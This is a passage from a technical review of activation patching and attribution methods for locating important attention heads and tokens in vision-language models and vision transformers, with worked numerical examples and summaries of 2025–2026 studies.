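Published scores often come from restoration alone, and a low score in such a study does not show that a head is irrelevant to the task. There are too many groups of heads to test them all, so some researchers instead fit a regression to the results of many random ablations.

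### Choosing what to measure

Every score described so far depends on a single number that represents the model's answer. Using a different measure of the answer can change which components look important, even when the activations and patches are the same.

A change in **probability** is easy to understand, but its size depends on the starting point. Suppose there are only two possible answers and a head always adds 2 to the logit difference. If it raises the difference from −1 to +1, the probability of the right answer rises from 27% to 73%, an indirect effect of about 46 percentage points. If it raises the difference from +4 to +6, the probability rises from 98.2% to 99.8%, an indirect effect of less than two percentage points.

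**Logit difference** avoids this, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree. Each head adds to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, so the head above would get a score of 2 in both cases. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as evidence that the picture shows an animal.

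A weakness of the logit difference is that a patch can raise it by damaging the model. Suppose the corrupted run gives "zebra" a logit of 1 and "horse" a logit of 3, and a patch disrupts the model so badly that both fall to 0. The logit difference rises from −2 to 0, a third of the way to the clean value of +4, even though the logit for "zebra" fell. Reporting the two logits separately reveals the problem.

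In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL, a model that describes images, a picture of two objects and a caption naming one of them, then patched in head outputs from another picture. They used a logit difference to measure how far each patch moved the model from its original answer towards the one they predicted. The high-scoring heads were mostly in layers 18 to 21 when the other picture had the objects in swapped positions, and mostly in layers 21 to 27 when one object was different. High-scoring heads are those that respond to whatever differs between the two pictures.

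**Accuracy** measures only whether the top answer is right. If five heads each add 1 to the logit difference, and the top answer becomes correct only when the difference rises by at least 3, patching any one of them leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy is therefore more useful for checking a finished selection of heads than for ranking individual heads.

**Image-text similarity** is the natural measure for CLIP. The model multiplies each similarity by a constant to get a logit, so the difference between an image's similarity to "a photo of a zebra" and its similarity to "a photo of a horse" is proportional to the logit difference. The constant cancels out of the recovered fraction. Similarity to the zebra caption alone is less reliable, because it may rise for reasons unrelated to zebras.

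**Pixel error** suits models that produce images, but it can favour the wrong output. Suppose the object covers 10% of the pixels in a black-and-white segmentation mask. An entirely black output has an error of 10%. An output with the right shape, shifted so far that it misses the object, has an error of 20%, because it gets both the object's pixels and the misplaced shape's pixels wrong. A patch that makes the model draw the object in the wrong place would therefore score worse than one that leaves the output black. Lower error is better, so a helpful patch gives a negative raw change. The recovered fraction is still positive, because its numerator and denominator are both negative.

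**Perplexity** is a common metric for models that write their answers. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and lower is better. Schaumlöffel and colleagues calculate the recovered fraction from perplexity, while Liu and colleagues, in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, apply the same formula to the negative log-probability. If perplexity is 2 with the object in the image, 32 without it and 8 after patching, the fraction is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8 by perplexity but 0.5 by log-probability. The two studies' fractions are therefore not directly comparable.

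### Locating objects and naming relations

In May 2026, Schaumlöffel and colleagues used recovered fractions to look for the heads that allow two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, to say where an object is. In these models, a vision transformer encodes the image, a small network translates the result, and a language model, or decoder, writes the answer. The researchers took 50 photographs and used software to paint over one object in a copy of each. For each head, they copied the activations at all prompt tokens from the run with the object into the run without it. They did this for two tasks, which were to give the coordinates of a box around the object and to answer whether the object was in the picture.

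Most heads scored close to zero. In LLaVA, the exceptions were mostly in layers 11 to 16, and in InternVL the highest-scoring heads were in layers 16 to 22. The ten best heads for locating the object and the ten best for recognising it had only two heads in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the two tasks rely on largely different heads.

The longer lists weaken that conclusion somewhat. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the top 50 heads for each task had 20 in common. Its decoder has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 50 would share two or three. The recognition scores may also be noisy. The models answered "yes" to this type of question 56% to 70% of the time when the object was gone, and if the answer barely changes between the two images, the denominator of the recovered fraction is small.

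Schaumlöffel and colleagues also tested the ranking by setting the outputs of more and more heads to zero and measuring how well the models still located objects. Removing the highest-scoring heads impaired localisation far more than removing the same number with scores near zero. Removing the best recognition heads also made localisation much worse, so a model probably has to identify an object before locating it.

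In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2026, first released in October 2025), Fu, Goldberg and colleagues applied the average indirect effect to relations such as "above" and "left of" in OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each prompt contained four example images, each showing a pair of objects in the same relation, followed by a new image and the name of one object in it. The model had to name the other object. In the uninformative version, each example showed a different relation. For each relation, Fu and colleagues selected the ten heads with the highest average indirect effects and summed their average activations to form a function vector.

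They then added the vector to the model's residual stream on new prompts without examples. On artificial images of objects that they had not used to build the vectors, Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 23.3% with the vector and 21.3% with ordinary examples. OpenFlamingo's was 11% with the vector and 9.4% with examples. The vectors did about as well as examples, but neither worked well. Function vectors had much larger effects in GPT-J, but Todd and colleagues tested them only on questions that the model could answer correctly when given examples.

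Qwen3-VL reached 72.2% on the same images after Fu and colleagues trained its function vectors on 1,000 further images, keeping the model itself frozen. This shows that a vector at one place in the network can make the model far better at the task. It is weak evidence that mediation found the right heads, because training can change the vector into something those heads never produced.

All the heads scored in these two studies are in the language decoder, as are those that Assouel and colleagues found in Qwen2-VL, so the results do not locate anything in the vision encoder. Layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA's decoder come after the entire encoder, a CLIP ViT-L/14 with 24 layers and 384 heads.

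Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested what the encoder passes on by replacing the image tokens covering an object, about 8% of the total, with an average token before they reached the decoder. The smaller LLaVA's localisation score fell from 35.3% to 5.9%, while replacing the same number of random tokens left it at 35.1%. The decoder evidently needs the tokens that cover the object, but this experiment cannot show which of the encoder's heads put the information in them. The same patching procedure would work inside the encoder, where scoring all 384 heads with 50 pairs of images would take 19,200 patched runs for each task.

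## Which images are compared, and how are the scores combined?

The choice of corrupted image defines the task being measured, however the researcher describes it, and so partly determines which heads score highly. Suppose the clean image shows a zebra on grass. If the corrupted image is a grey rectangle, a head that detects grass gets credit along with a head that detects stripes, because both carry information that the grey image lacks. If the corrupted image shows a horse on the same grass, only the stripe detector gets credit, because the grass is in both images.

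### Ways of corrupting an image

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves | Does the result resemble the model's usual inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on embeddings | Almost everything in the picture, if strong | Any question in words | No |
| Blur | Fine detail, such as stripes and letters | Colours and layout | Partly, since some photographs are blurred |
| Diffusion noise | Fine detail first, then everything | Large shapes, if mild | Only if very mild |
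| Uniform colour | The whole picture | Any question in words, and position embeddings | No |
| Painting the object out | The object | The background and its clues | Mostly, apart from artefacts |
| Semantic pair | One property, by design | Whatever the two photographs share | Yes |

In the BLIP experiment described in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, the noise was a random multiplier with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. This is a large disturbance, since the multiplier is negative about 42% of the time. The researchers chose 5 after trying strengths from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs for each. They wanted enough noise that restoring a state was not trivial, but not so much that restoring one could no longer help.

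The noise was added after BLIP's image encoder, so every activation inside the vision transformer was the same in both runs, and patching one would have changed nothing. Scoring the encoder's own components requires corrupting the pixels or the patch embeddings at its input. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses noise. It adds Gaussian noise of three standard deviations to all visual tokens, which brings accuracy down to chance.

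Noise can also push a model away from any sensible answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank et al., 2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B a picture of one coloured shape and asked where the shape was. The model's top word was always "center", "left" or "right". With random pixels in place of the picture, its top word was "now" for all 400 questions, so a logit difference between "left" and "right" in that run compares two words that were not the model's answer.

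Blur, by contrast, may not remove enough. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested three models on photographs with 15 kinds of severe corruption, including blur, fog and noise. Average accuracy fell by only 8 to 12 percentage points. Most answers stayed the same, so a patch would have had little to restore for many images.

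Diffusion noise is used to train image generators, which learn to remove it. It shrinks the pixel values while adding Gaussian noise, so a zebra's stripes disappear before its outline does. The experimenter can adjust the strength smoothly, but can't use this noise to remove the zebra and keep the grass around it.

A uniform colour removes the whole picture, yet the model may still guess the right answer from the question. With a black image, Qwen3-VL-4B answered about a quarter of Salazar and colleagues' questions about artificial shapes correctly, which is what chance would give with four options. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, correct for such guesses when they insert activations from a grey image into a clean run:

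share of image-dependent answers kept = (share still right − share right with the image gone) ÷ (1 − share right with the image gone)

If 25% of answers stay the same without the image and 70% stay the same after a patch at layer 12, the corrected share is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.6.

Painting the object out, as Żukowska and colleagues did, comes much closer to isolating the object. But the rest of the image can still suggest what was removed, as a saddle, a shadow or a savannah suggests which animal was there. The models that Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested often still reported seeing an object after its removal. The editing software may also leave marks that the vision model responds to. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to swap one element of a photograph for another, for example putting a man on a chair instead of on sand, and this sometimes introduced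 artefacts such as extra fingers.

The researchers mainly paired ordinary photographs whose labels differ in one respect. Besides the puppy and the goat, they used objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings, and faces with different expressions. Paired photographs can still differ in pose or lighting, but the researchers argue that small differences in context should not matter because vision transformers recognise objects against many backgrounds. This argument is reasonable for the model's final answer but less convincing for individual activations, which may change with the background even when the answer doesn't.

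Some questions allow a much more closely matched pair. Salazar and colleagues mirrored photographs to swap "left" and "right", which keeps every object and texture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) kept the image the same and changed the prompt, so that the model answered either from the picture or from its prior knowledge. Nothing in that design is off-distribution, but if the vision encoder never receives the prompt, its activations are identical in both runs, so the method can locate components only in the language model.

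### When the choice changes the result

Similar kinds of image damage tend to give similar results. Bhutani and colleagues damaged images with blur, noise or darkness, then restored all the image tokens at one layer of the language model at a time. This repairs the answer in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the model has already moved the information elsewhere. They recorded the layer at which the repair rate fell to half its initial value. Within any one model, this layer varied between the three kinds of damage by at most 1.44 layers on one benchmark and 1.10 on another, although the models had 28 to 48 layers. They had adjusted each kind of damage to reduce accuracy by about 15 percentage points, so the results don't show whether a slight blur and heavy noise would also give similar layers.

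Salazar and colleagues likewise found little difference between random, black and white pixels for questions about the relation between two objects. After they inserted text-token activations from the clean run, the model answered between 94.7% and 95.1% of these questions correctly, depending on the pixels. Recognition accuracy varied more, from 81.9% with random pixels to 91.7% with black or white ones.

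Replacing an image with random pixels and replacing it with another photograph led to opposite conclusions about the text tokens. When Salazar and colleagues used pairs of photographs showing different objects, patching the text tokens in every layer changed the answer in only 3.3% of recognition questions, so these tokens seemed irrelevant. When random pixels replaced the second photograph, patching the same tokens produced the right answer 81.9% of the time.

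Salazar and colleagues explain this as competition between image tokens and text tokens. In a pair, the image tokens still represent an object, and the model relies on them more than on the text tokens for recognition. Random pixels contain no competing object, so the text tokens determine the answer. Salazar and colleagues conclude that pairs reveal the route a model normally uses, while corrupted images can reveal a fallback route. Similarly, an attention head that scores highly under noise may be a backup that contributes little on ordinary images.

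The methods also disagree on BLIP. With Gaussian noise, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* found large effects only in the last layer's feed-forward block. With semantic pairs, it found them in the middle layers, and the Stable Diffusion images gave similar results to the pairs. The earlier BLIP experiment also used noise and also found that only the final layer of the question encoder mattered much, so that finding may be a product of the noise. But the case for the pairs rests partly on the fact that middle layers matter in other transformers. Nobody knows independently which layers matter in BLIP, so the comparison doesn't show which method is right.

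These comparisons all concern the parts of a model that process text or combine it with image tokens. Piórczyński and colleagues patched the vision encoder itself, restoring the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time. The block that recovered the most performance differed between models and could differ between corruptions. With one exception, no block recovered more than about half of the lost performance. Until someone shows that heads in vision encoders keep their ranking across corruptions, a ranking from one corruption method is best read as applying only to that method.

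### Zero or an average

An experimenter who ablates a component has to put something in place of its activation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives a useful way to compare the options, by splitting a head's output into two parts:

output = average over a reference set + deviation for this input

Replacing an activation with its average removes only its deviation from that average, while replacing it with zero removes the average as well. Suppose a head outputs 11 for zebras, 9 for horses and 10 on average. Setting its output to 10 on a zebra image removes what distinguishes the zebra. Setting it to 0 also removes the constant 10. Later layers were trained with that constant present, so they may fail without it for reasons unrelated to zebras.

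Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, measured how much this matters. They studied registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and give the model somewhere to store information about the whole image. A linear classifier on the class token of a small DINOv3 model recognised 62.0% of ImageNet images. With the registers set to zero in every layer, this fell to 25.4%, which makes the registers look indispensable. Then they tried three other replacements:

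- the registers' average activations (62.1%)
- random noise with the same mean and variance (62.0%)
- registers taken from other images (62.0%)

The model needed something register-like in those places, but not the registers of that particular image. The same was true for segmentation and for matching patches between images. In DINOv3, the other replacements barely altered the patch tokens' final vectors (cosine similarity with the originals was at least 0.998), so little of the variation in the registers was reaching the patches. Parodi and colleagues used a frozen model and replaced the registers in all layers at once, so their result does not cover fine-tuned models or single layers.

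Replacing an activation with its average can reduce accuracy as much as replacing it with zeros. When Parodi and colleagues tried both on the class token, accuracy fell to 0.1% each time, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The classifier relies on how the class token differs from image to image, and the average removes those differences.

In language models the two replacements sometimes agree. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), switching off five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on maths word problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), tests of whether a model needed a circuit gave 81% with zeros, 74% with averages and 75% with activations from other inputs. The choice can matter more when nearly the whole network is replaced. When *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the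 circuit, 33% of predictions survived with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with activations from other inputs. Zeros made the registers look more important than they were, but here they made a circuit look more sufficient, so readers can't correct for zero ablation by assuming that it always makes models perform worse.

The choice of images for the average also matters. Inserting an average over many classes removes the task information, but an average over only zebra photographs still encodes "zebra" and leaves that information in place. The number of images matters much less, at least for registers. When Parodi and colleagues varied it from 100 to 5,000, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

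### Combining scores from many images

Suppose that patching one head produces these logit differences on four images:

| Image | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Gap | Regained | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.00 |

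Dividing the mean amount regained by the mean gap gives 5.5 ÷ 16.1 = 0.34, close to the result for each of the first three images. The mean of the four fractions is 1.48, which would mean that the head restores more than the whole answer. This mean is so high because the corruption hardly worked on image 4, leaving a small gap to divide by. If the patch had moved image 4's score by the same amount in the other direction, the mean of the fractions would have been −1.02 and the ratio of the means 0.28.

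The ratio of the means is a weighted average of the fractions, with each image weighted by its gap, so image 4 has a weight of 0.6%. However, one image with a very large gap can dominate the ratio. If image 1 had a gap of 60 and the head regained none of it, the ratio would fall to 0.05, even though the head works as before on the other images. The median fraction, 0.33 in the table, resists both problems.

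Salazar and colleagues handle tiny gaps by clipping the fractions, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This would lower the mean in the table to 0.48. Clipping also hides any component that works against the answer, and it turns random variation into a positive score. A head with fractions of −0.4 on half the images and +0.4 on the other half averages 0 before clipping and 0.2 afterwards.

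Bhutani and colleagues count how many answers a patch repairs, then divide by the number repaired when they restore the image tokens before the language model. Because they don't compute a fraction for each image, no image can count for more than one repaired answer. Like any measure based on accuracy, though, the count misses a head that moves the answer in the right direction without changing it.

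A researcher also has to decide whether to average signed effects or their absolute sizes. Signed effects cancel when a head helps on some images and harms on others. Averaging absolute sizes prevents this, but it also prevents noise from cancelling. If a head has no real effect and its measured effect varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, its average absolute effect stays near 0.8 however many images the researcher adds, while its signed average typically shrinks to about 0.1 with 100 images. Signed averages are therefore suited to finding heads that support an answer, and absolute averages to finding heads that influence it at all. Absolute averages need to be compared with a baseline, such as the same measure for random heads.

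### Which images to keep, and how many

Researchers usually discard images that the model gets wrong, because a model that cannot do a task has no mechanism for researchers to locate. The BLIP experiment used only questions about colour, which the model answered with 80.23% accuracy, compared with 3.27% for counting questions. The counting figure is low partly because BLIP wrote digits where the dataset expected words. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, BLIP gave exactly the right answer to only 16.1% of questions about subjects, verbs and objects, and the researchers drew their 500 examples for that task from the questions it answered correctly.

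A model can answer correctly by luck, particularly when a question offers two options. The same researchers put the right option first in half the examples, so that a model's tendency to choose the first option could not distort the results. Bhutani and colleagues kept a type of question only if the model's accuracy on clean images was significantly better than chance. This excluded LLaVA's answers about distance.

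Salazar and colleagues required the model to answer correctly on both images in a pair. Bhutani and colleagues required a correct answer on the clean image and a wrong one on the damaged image, which ensures there is something to repair. Their filter left between 61 and 85 of 149 images, depending on the model. The model was probably less certain about these images even before they were damaged, since moderate damage was enough to change its answer. The filter also selects different images for different models, so some of the difference between two models' results may come from the images. Using only images that pass for both models would remove that problem but would leave a smaller sample.

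Published samples are small. Schaumlöffel and colleagues scored heads on 50 pairs of images. Whether 50 is enough depends on how much a head's effect varies between images. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √(number of images)

If the recovered fraction has a standard deviation of 0.3, 50 images give a margin of about 0.08. That is enough to distinguish a score of 0.3 from 0, but not a score of 0.05 from 0. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 860 images. Even if each head's score is precise, another sample of images could produce a different top ten.

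Rerunning an image with new noise does not replace testing a new image. The BLIP experiment ran each of 200 questions ten times, so its 2,000 results cover only 200 questions. Bhutani and colleagues account for this kind of repetition when they calculate uncertainty by resampling whole images, keeping the blurred, noisy and dark versions of each together.

Tests that use random corruption still need to be repeated. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) ran most of their models ten times and recorded the highest fraction recovered by any single token. For Qwen-2.5, this averaged 0.54 with diffusion noise (standard deviation 0.38 between runs) and 0.80 with blur (standard deviation 0.09). A single run with diffusion noise could therefore have given a very different result. The highest of hundreds of noisy scores also tends to be too high, because it is likely to come from a token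 whose score was raised by chance.

### Objects that move

A patch position has no fixed meaning across images, unlike the last token of a name. For example, patch 45 may cover a zebra's head in one photograph and sky in another.

Suppose a zebra covers 20 of 196 patches and appears in a random place in each photograph. Restoring any one of its patches recovers 0.2 of the answer, and restoring any other patch recovers nothing. Averaging the scores by position gives every position about 0.2 × 20 ÷ 196 = 0.02, so the map is flat and no patch appears to matter much.

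Averaging the activations themselves has the same problem. Piórczyński and colleagues measured how corruption changed every token and divided the total squared change into parts shared by all tokens, by tokens at the same position, and by tokens in the same image, plus a remainder. The remainder was by far the largest part in every layer they examined, so a token's position was of little use in predicting how corruption had changed it.

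Averaging all the tokens of an image into one vector made the shared part the largest in almost every layer. Corrections based on averages then worked well. Corruption had reduced the accuracy of a probe that recognised scene types from 94.5% to 57.6%, and the correction raised it to 84.0%. The same kind of correction applied token by token recovered none of the accuracy that a full model had lost in answering questions. Averages over images are therefore more promising for the class token, which summarises every image at the same position, than for patch tokens.

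One way to avoid this problem is to align images by object instead of by position. Huang and Chang could do this because they drew the shapes themselves and knew which token covered the rectangle. With photographs, a researcher needs a box or mask for each object, and can then average the scores separately for patches on the object, at its edge and elsewhere.

Researchers can also patch a group of tokens together. How many tokens they need depends on how they choose them. When Piórczyński and colleagues restored random patches in the encoder's last layer, they needed about a third of the patches to recover half of the accuracy lost to noise. Choosing patches with large or variable activations helped little, and they concluded that the damage was not confined to a small region. Bhutani and colleagues ranked tokens by an estimate of each one's effect on the answer, and recovered half of the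 achievable repairs with 12 to 23 tokens in four vision encoders. Matching this with random tokens took far more, about 127 of 576 in LLaVA.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Both found that random selection needs a large share of the tokens. Bhutani and colleagues' ranking also used the question, so it could find the few patches that mattered for that question, which can't be identified from activation size. Their result also suggests that testing tokens one at a time can be misleading, because if it takes a dozen to repair half the answers, each may appear to do little alone.

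Patching a head's output at every token avoids the alignment problem, because the score is for the whole head rather than a position in the image. This is the safest choice for semantic pairs. Copying one token from a photograph of a puppy to the same position in a photograph of a goat might put an ear in the middle of the grass, whereas copying the head's output at every token keeps the arrangement intact. Finding out which image patches mattered still requires scoring tokens or regions.

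### Do the important patches lie on the object?

Kumar S and colleagues tested this directly in August 2026. They gave CLIP an image and a description of something in it, such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and added Gaussian noise to the image. They then restored one token at one layer at a time and calculated how much of the lost image-text similarity returned. For each token they also measured its patch's overlap with a box around the described object:

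overlap = area shared by patch and box ÷ area covered by either

Across 100 samples, the correlation between a token's recovered fraction and its overlap was 0.062. In six larger models, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that the tokens with the strongest effects are often not on the object.

Their overlap measure makes this conclusion less certain than the correlation suggests, because it is normally used to compare two boxes of similar size, and a patch is usually much smaller than an object. A patch that lies wholly inside a box has an overlap of 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 if the box covers 20 patches, and 0.01 if it covers 100. Kumar S and colleagues give the example of a token with a recovered fraction of 0.718 and an overlap of "only" 0.049, but that token could lie entirely inside a box of about 20 patches.

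When researchers pool several images, the measure also mixes patch position with object size. A patch in the centre of a large object gets a lower overlap than a patch half inside a small one. Box size does not distort the correlation this way within a single image, because every patch fully inside the box has the same overlap.

Even then, the correlation can be low when the important token is inside the box. For example, if an image has 196 patches, the box covers 20 of them, and the only token with any effect is inside the box, the correlation between effect and overlap is only about 0.21, because the other 19 patches in the box have the same overlap but no effect. A correlation of 0.062 is lower than that, but it should not be judged against a maximum of 1.

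Other results in the paper are mixed. Several of CLIP's highest-scoring tokens lay entirely outside the box. But when Kumar S and colleagues compared the tokens that had the largest effects with those that overlapped the box most, the two lists for LLaVA-1.5 had about two tokens in common. If each list contained about ten tokens, as the reported scores imply, two random lists drawn from 576 tokens would share about 0.2 on average. That difference would make the object's patches far more likely than others to be important. The SmolVLM results deserve little weight because they come from a single run and include a negative value for a measure of shared tokens that can't be negative.

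A better measure would be the share of each patch that lies inside the box, which is 1 for any patch fully on the object. Researchers could then compare the average recovered fraction inside and outside the box. If these averages were 0.06 and 0.02, the object's patches would matter three times as much on average as the patches outside, regardless of the object's size.

A token outside the box can be important even if the model isn't using the background. By the later layers, the token for a patch of sky may hold information about the lady in the blue shirt, because large models appear to reuse such tokens as working space. Restoring tokens in later layers shows where the model has stored the information, whereas restoring them at the encoder's input, before any attention has taken place, would show which parts of the picture matter.

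## Can gradients replace one-by-one interventions?

Patching each ViT-B/16 head at each token takes about 1.4 million runs for 50 pairs of images. An approximation called attribution patching scores the same activations with 100 ordinary runs and 50 backward passes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives the general rule that compute grows with the number of examples times the number of components for exact patching, but only with the number of examples for attribution patching.

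### From a patch to a gradient

Suppose a component's activation is *a* in the corrupted run and *a*′ in the clean run, and M is the logit difference. The exact effect of patching is M(*a*′) − M(*a*), and finding M(*a*′) takes a new run. The gradient of M at *a* is the rate at which M responds to a tiny change in each entry of the activation. If that rate held all the way from *a* to *a*′, the effect would be

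estimated effect = (*a*′ − *a*) · gradient of M at *a*

Say an activation with two entries is (1, 2) in the corrupted run and (3, 1) in the clean run, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2). The estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8.

The saving comes from the backward pass, which also supplies gradients during training. It works back from the output through the layers, so one pass gives the gradient at every activation in the network. *AtP* (2024) therefore counts two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, however many components there are.

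A gradient from the corrupted run estimates the effect of restoring a component, and a gradient from the clean run estimates the effect of damaging it. Both estimates require an outcome that varies smoothly with the activations. Accuracy is unsuitable because a tiny change in an activation almost never changes the top answer, so its gradient is nearly always zero.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same approximation to connections, in a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). For a connection from a sender to a later receiver,

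score = change in the sender's output between the two runs · gradient of M at the receiver's input

Any sender's change can be multiplied by any later receiver's gradient, so scoring thousands of connections takes no extra passes.

### When the gradient is nearly zero

The gradient approximation fails when the outcome levels off. Suppose an early head detects stripes, and a later head uses that signal to set its attention weight on the zebra. The later head scores the zebra 6 points above the rest of the picture with the signal and 6 points below without it. Softmax, which converts scores into attention weights, gives the zebra a weight of 99.75% in the first case and 0.25% in the second. If the logit difference is 6 × weight − 2, it is about +4 with the signal and −2 without it.

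Damaging the early head lowers the logit difference by 5.97. At the clean end, where the attention weight is already close to 100%, the gradient is 0.0148 per point of attention score. The score changes by −12 points, so the gradient estimate is −12 × 0.0148 = −0.18, about 3% of the true effect. The corrupted end is equally flat, so a gradient taken there also underestimates the effect.

Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient at several points along the way:

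| Attention score | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.27 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The average is 0.497, and −12 × 0.497 = −5.96, almost exactly the true effect. With enough points the error disappears, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. The gradient at the midpoint alone is 1.5, which would overestimate the effect threefold. Real networks may often curve more gently than this example. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), midpoint gradients gave estimates closer to exact patching than starting-point gradients did in most of the places tested.

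EAP-IG, the integrated-gradient form of EAP, moves the whole input from clean to corrupted in a few steps and averages every connection's gradient over those steps. Following a separate path for each component would take more compute than patching, because it would replace one patched run with six gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes EAP-IG as a remedy for places where the outcome is locally flat.

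But moving everything together changes what the score measures. Take the redundant pair of stripe detectors again, where the model needs only A or B:

logit difference = 6 × (A + B, capped at 1) − 2

Both signals are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. As they decrease together, each has a gradient of 0 for the first half of the path and 6 for the second half. The average is 3, so each detector scores −3. Exact patching gives 0 for damaging one detector and 6 for restoring one, so the integrated gradient doesn't approximate patching one head in either direction. It divides the effect between the two detectors, which may be more useful for finding redundant heads.

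### How close the estimates come

In language models, attribution patching often finds the strongest components. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared it with exact patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.983, and 90% of their top 50 heads were the same. The full rankings had a correlation of only 0.60, so the order of the weaker heads was much less reliable.

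Close agreement between attribution patching and exact patching in one model does not guarantee it in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.089, not significantly different from zero. Attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for one kind of input change, but exact patching gave a negative effect for that same change.

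Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of such errors in language models. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function told them almost nothing about it (the correlation was 0.04). They therefore add a second term to the estimate:

corrected estimate = first estimate + ½ × curvature of M along the patch

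If the second term is large compared with the first, the first is unreliable. In the stripe example, the second term is −1.06 and the first is −0.18, a ratio of about 6, so the check correctly flags the first term as unreliable. The corrected estimate of −1.24 is still far from −5.97. Zhang and Wang handle large patches by splitting them into smaller steps and correcting each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

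Another remedy is to patch a small sample of components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that many components' errors on the same prompt have the same sign, so its method adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. If five sampled errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, every unchecked estimate rises by 0.2. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. However, the unchecked estimates stay in the same order, so this version improves the estimated effect sizes more than the choice of components.

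Gradients appear to need more correction in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used attribution patching to select neurons in a supervised ViT. With ordinary gradients and a simple selection rule, the circuits averaged 23.0% faithfulness over a range of sizes, slightly worse than the 24.9% of random circuits. A better selection rule raised this to 26.3%. Also correcting the gradients, by blocking parts of the backward pass through attention and normalisation, raised it to 61.4%.

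The size of the improvement depended on the model and the type of unit. For neurons in CLIP, the gradient correction raised faithfulness by only about two percentage points. The same study tested features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express the residual stream as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For these features, the correction raised faithfulness from 74.2% to 94.1% in the supervised ViT and from 52.2% to 82.3% in CLIP. A poor result with ordinary gradients is therefore weak evidence against gradient methods in general.

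### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a unit whose relevance is 6, they receive 4 and 2. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the usual rule for activation functions, that relevance passes through unchanged. Relevance therefore does not shrink where the activation function is flat, whereas a gradient would shrink to almost nothing.

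The method originally scored pixels, but a researcher can score components by stopping the calculation at their layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did this for attention heads in a text transformer. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) follows relevance through one chosen unit. In VGG-16, an image classifier that is not a transformer, a unit for "animal on branch" received relevance from units for feathers, fur and horizontal structures.

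*RelP* (2025) combines this idea with patching. Its score is still an activation difference multiplied by a coefficient, but the coefficient comes from relevance rules instead of an ordinary gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that these rules change only the backward pass.

Relevance rules can also miss activations that matter. They usually treat attention weights as constants, so they would give a score of zero to the early stripe detector in the example above, whose whole effect comes from changing those weights. This may matter less in practice, since patching a whole state kept 0.90 of its effect when *Whose Effect Is It?* froze the attention weights.

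*HiLRP* (2026) provides relevance rules for many kinds of attention in vision transformers, but its results are maps over pixels. The closest thing to a test on internal units is the gradient correction in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, which also splits the output into contributions that add up to it, apart from a bias term.

### Paths of neurons

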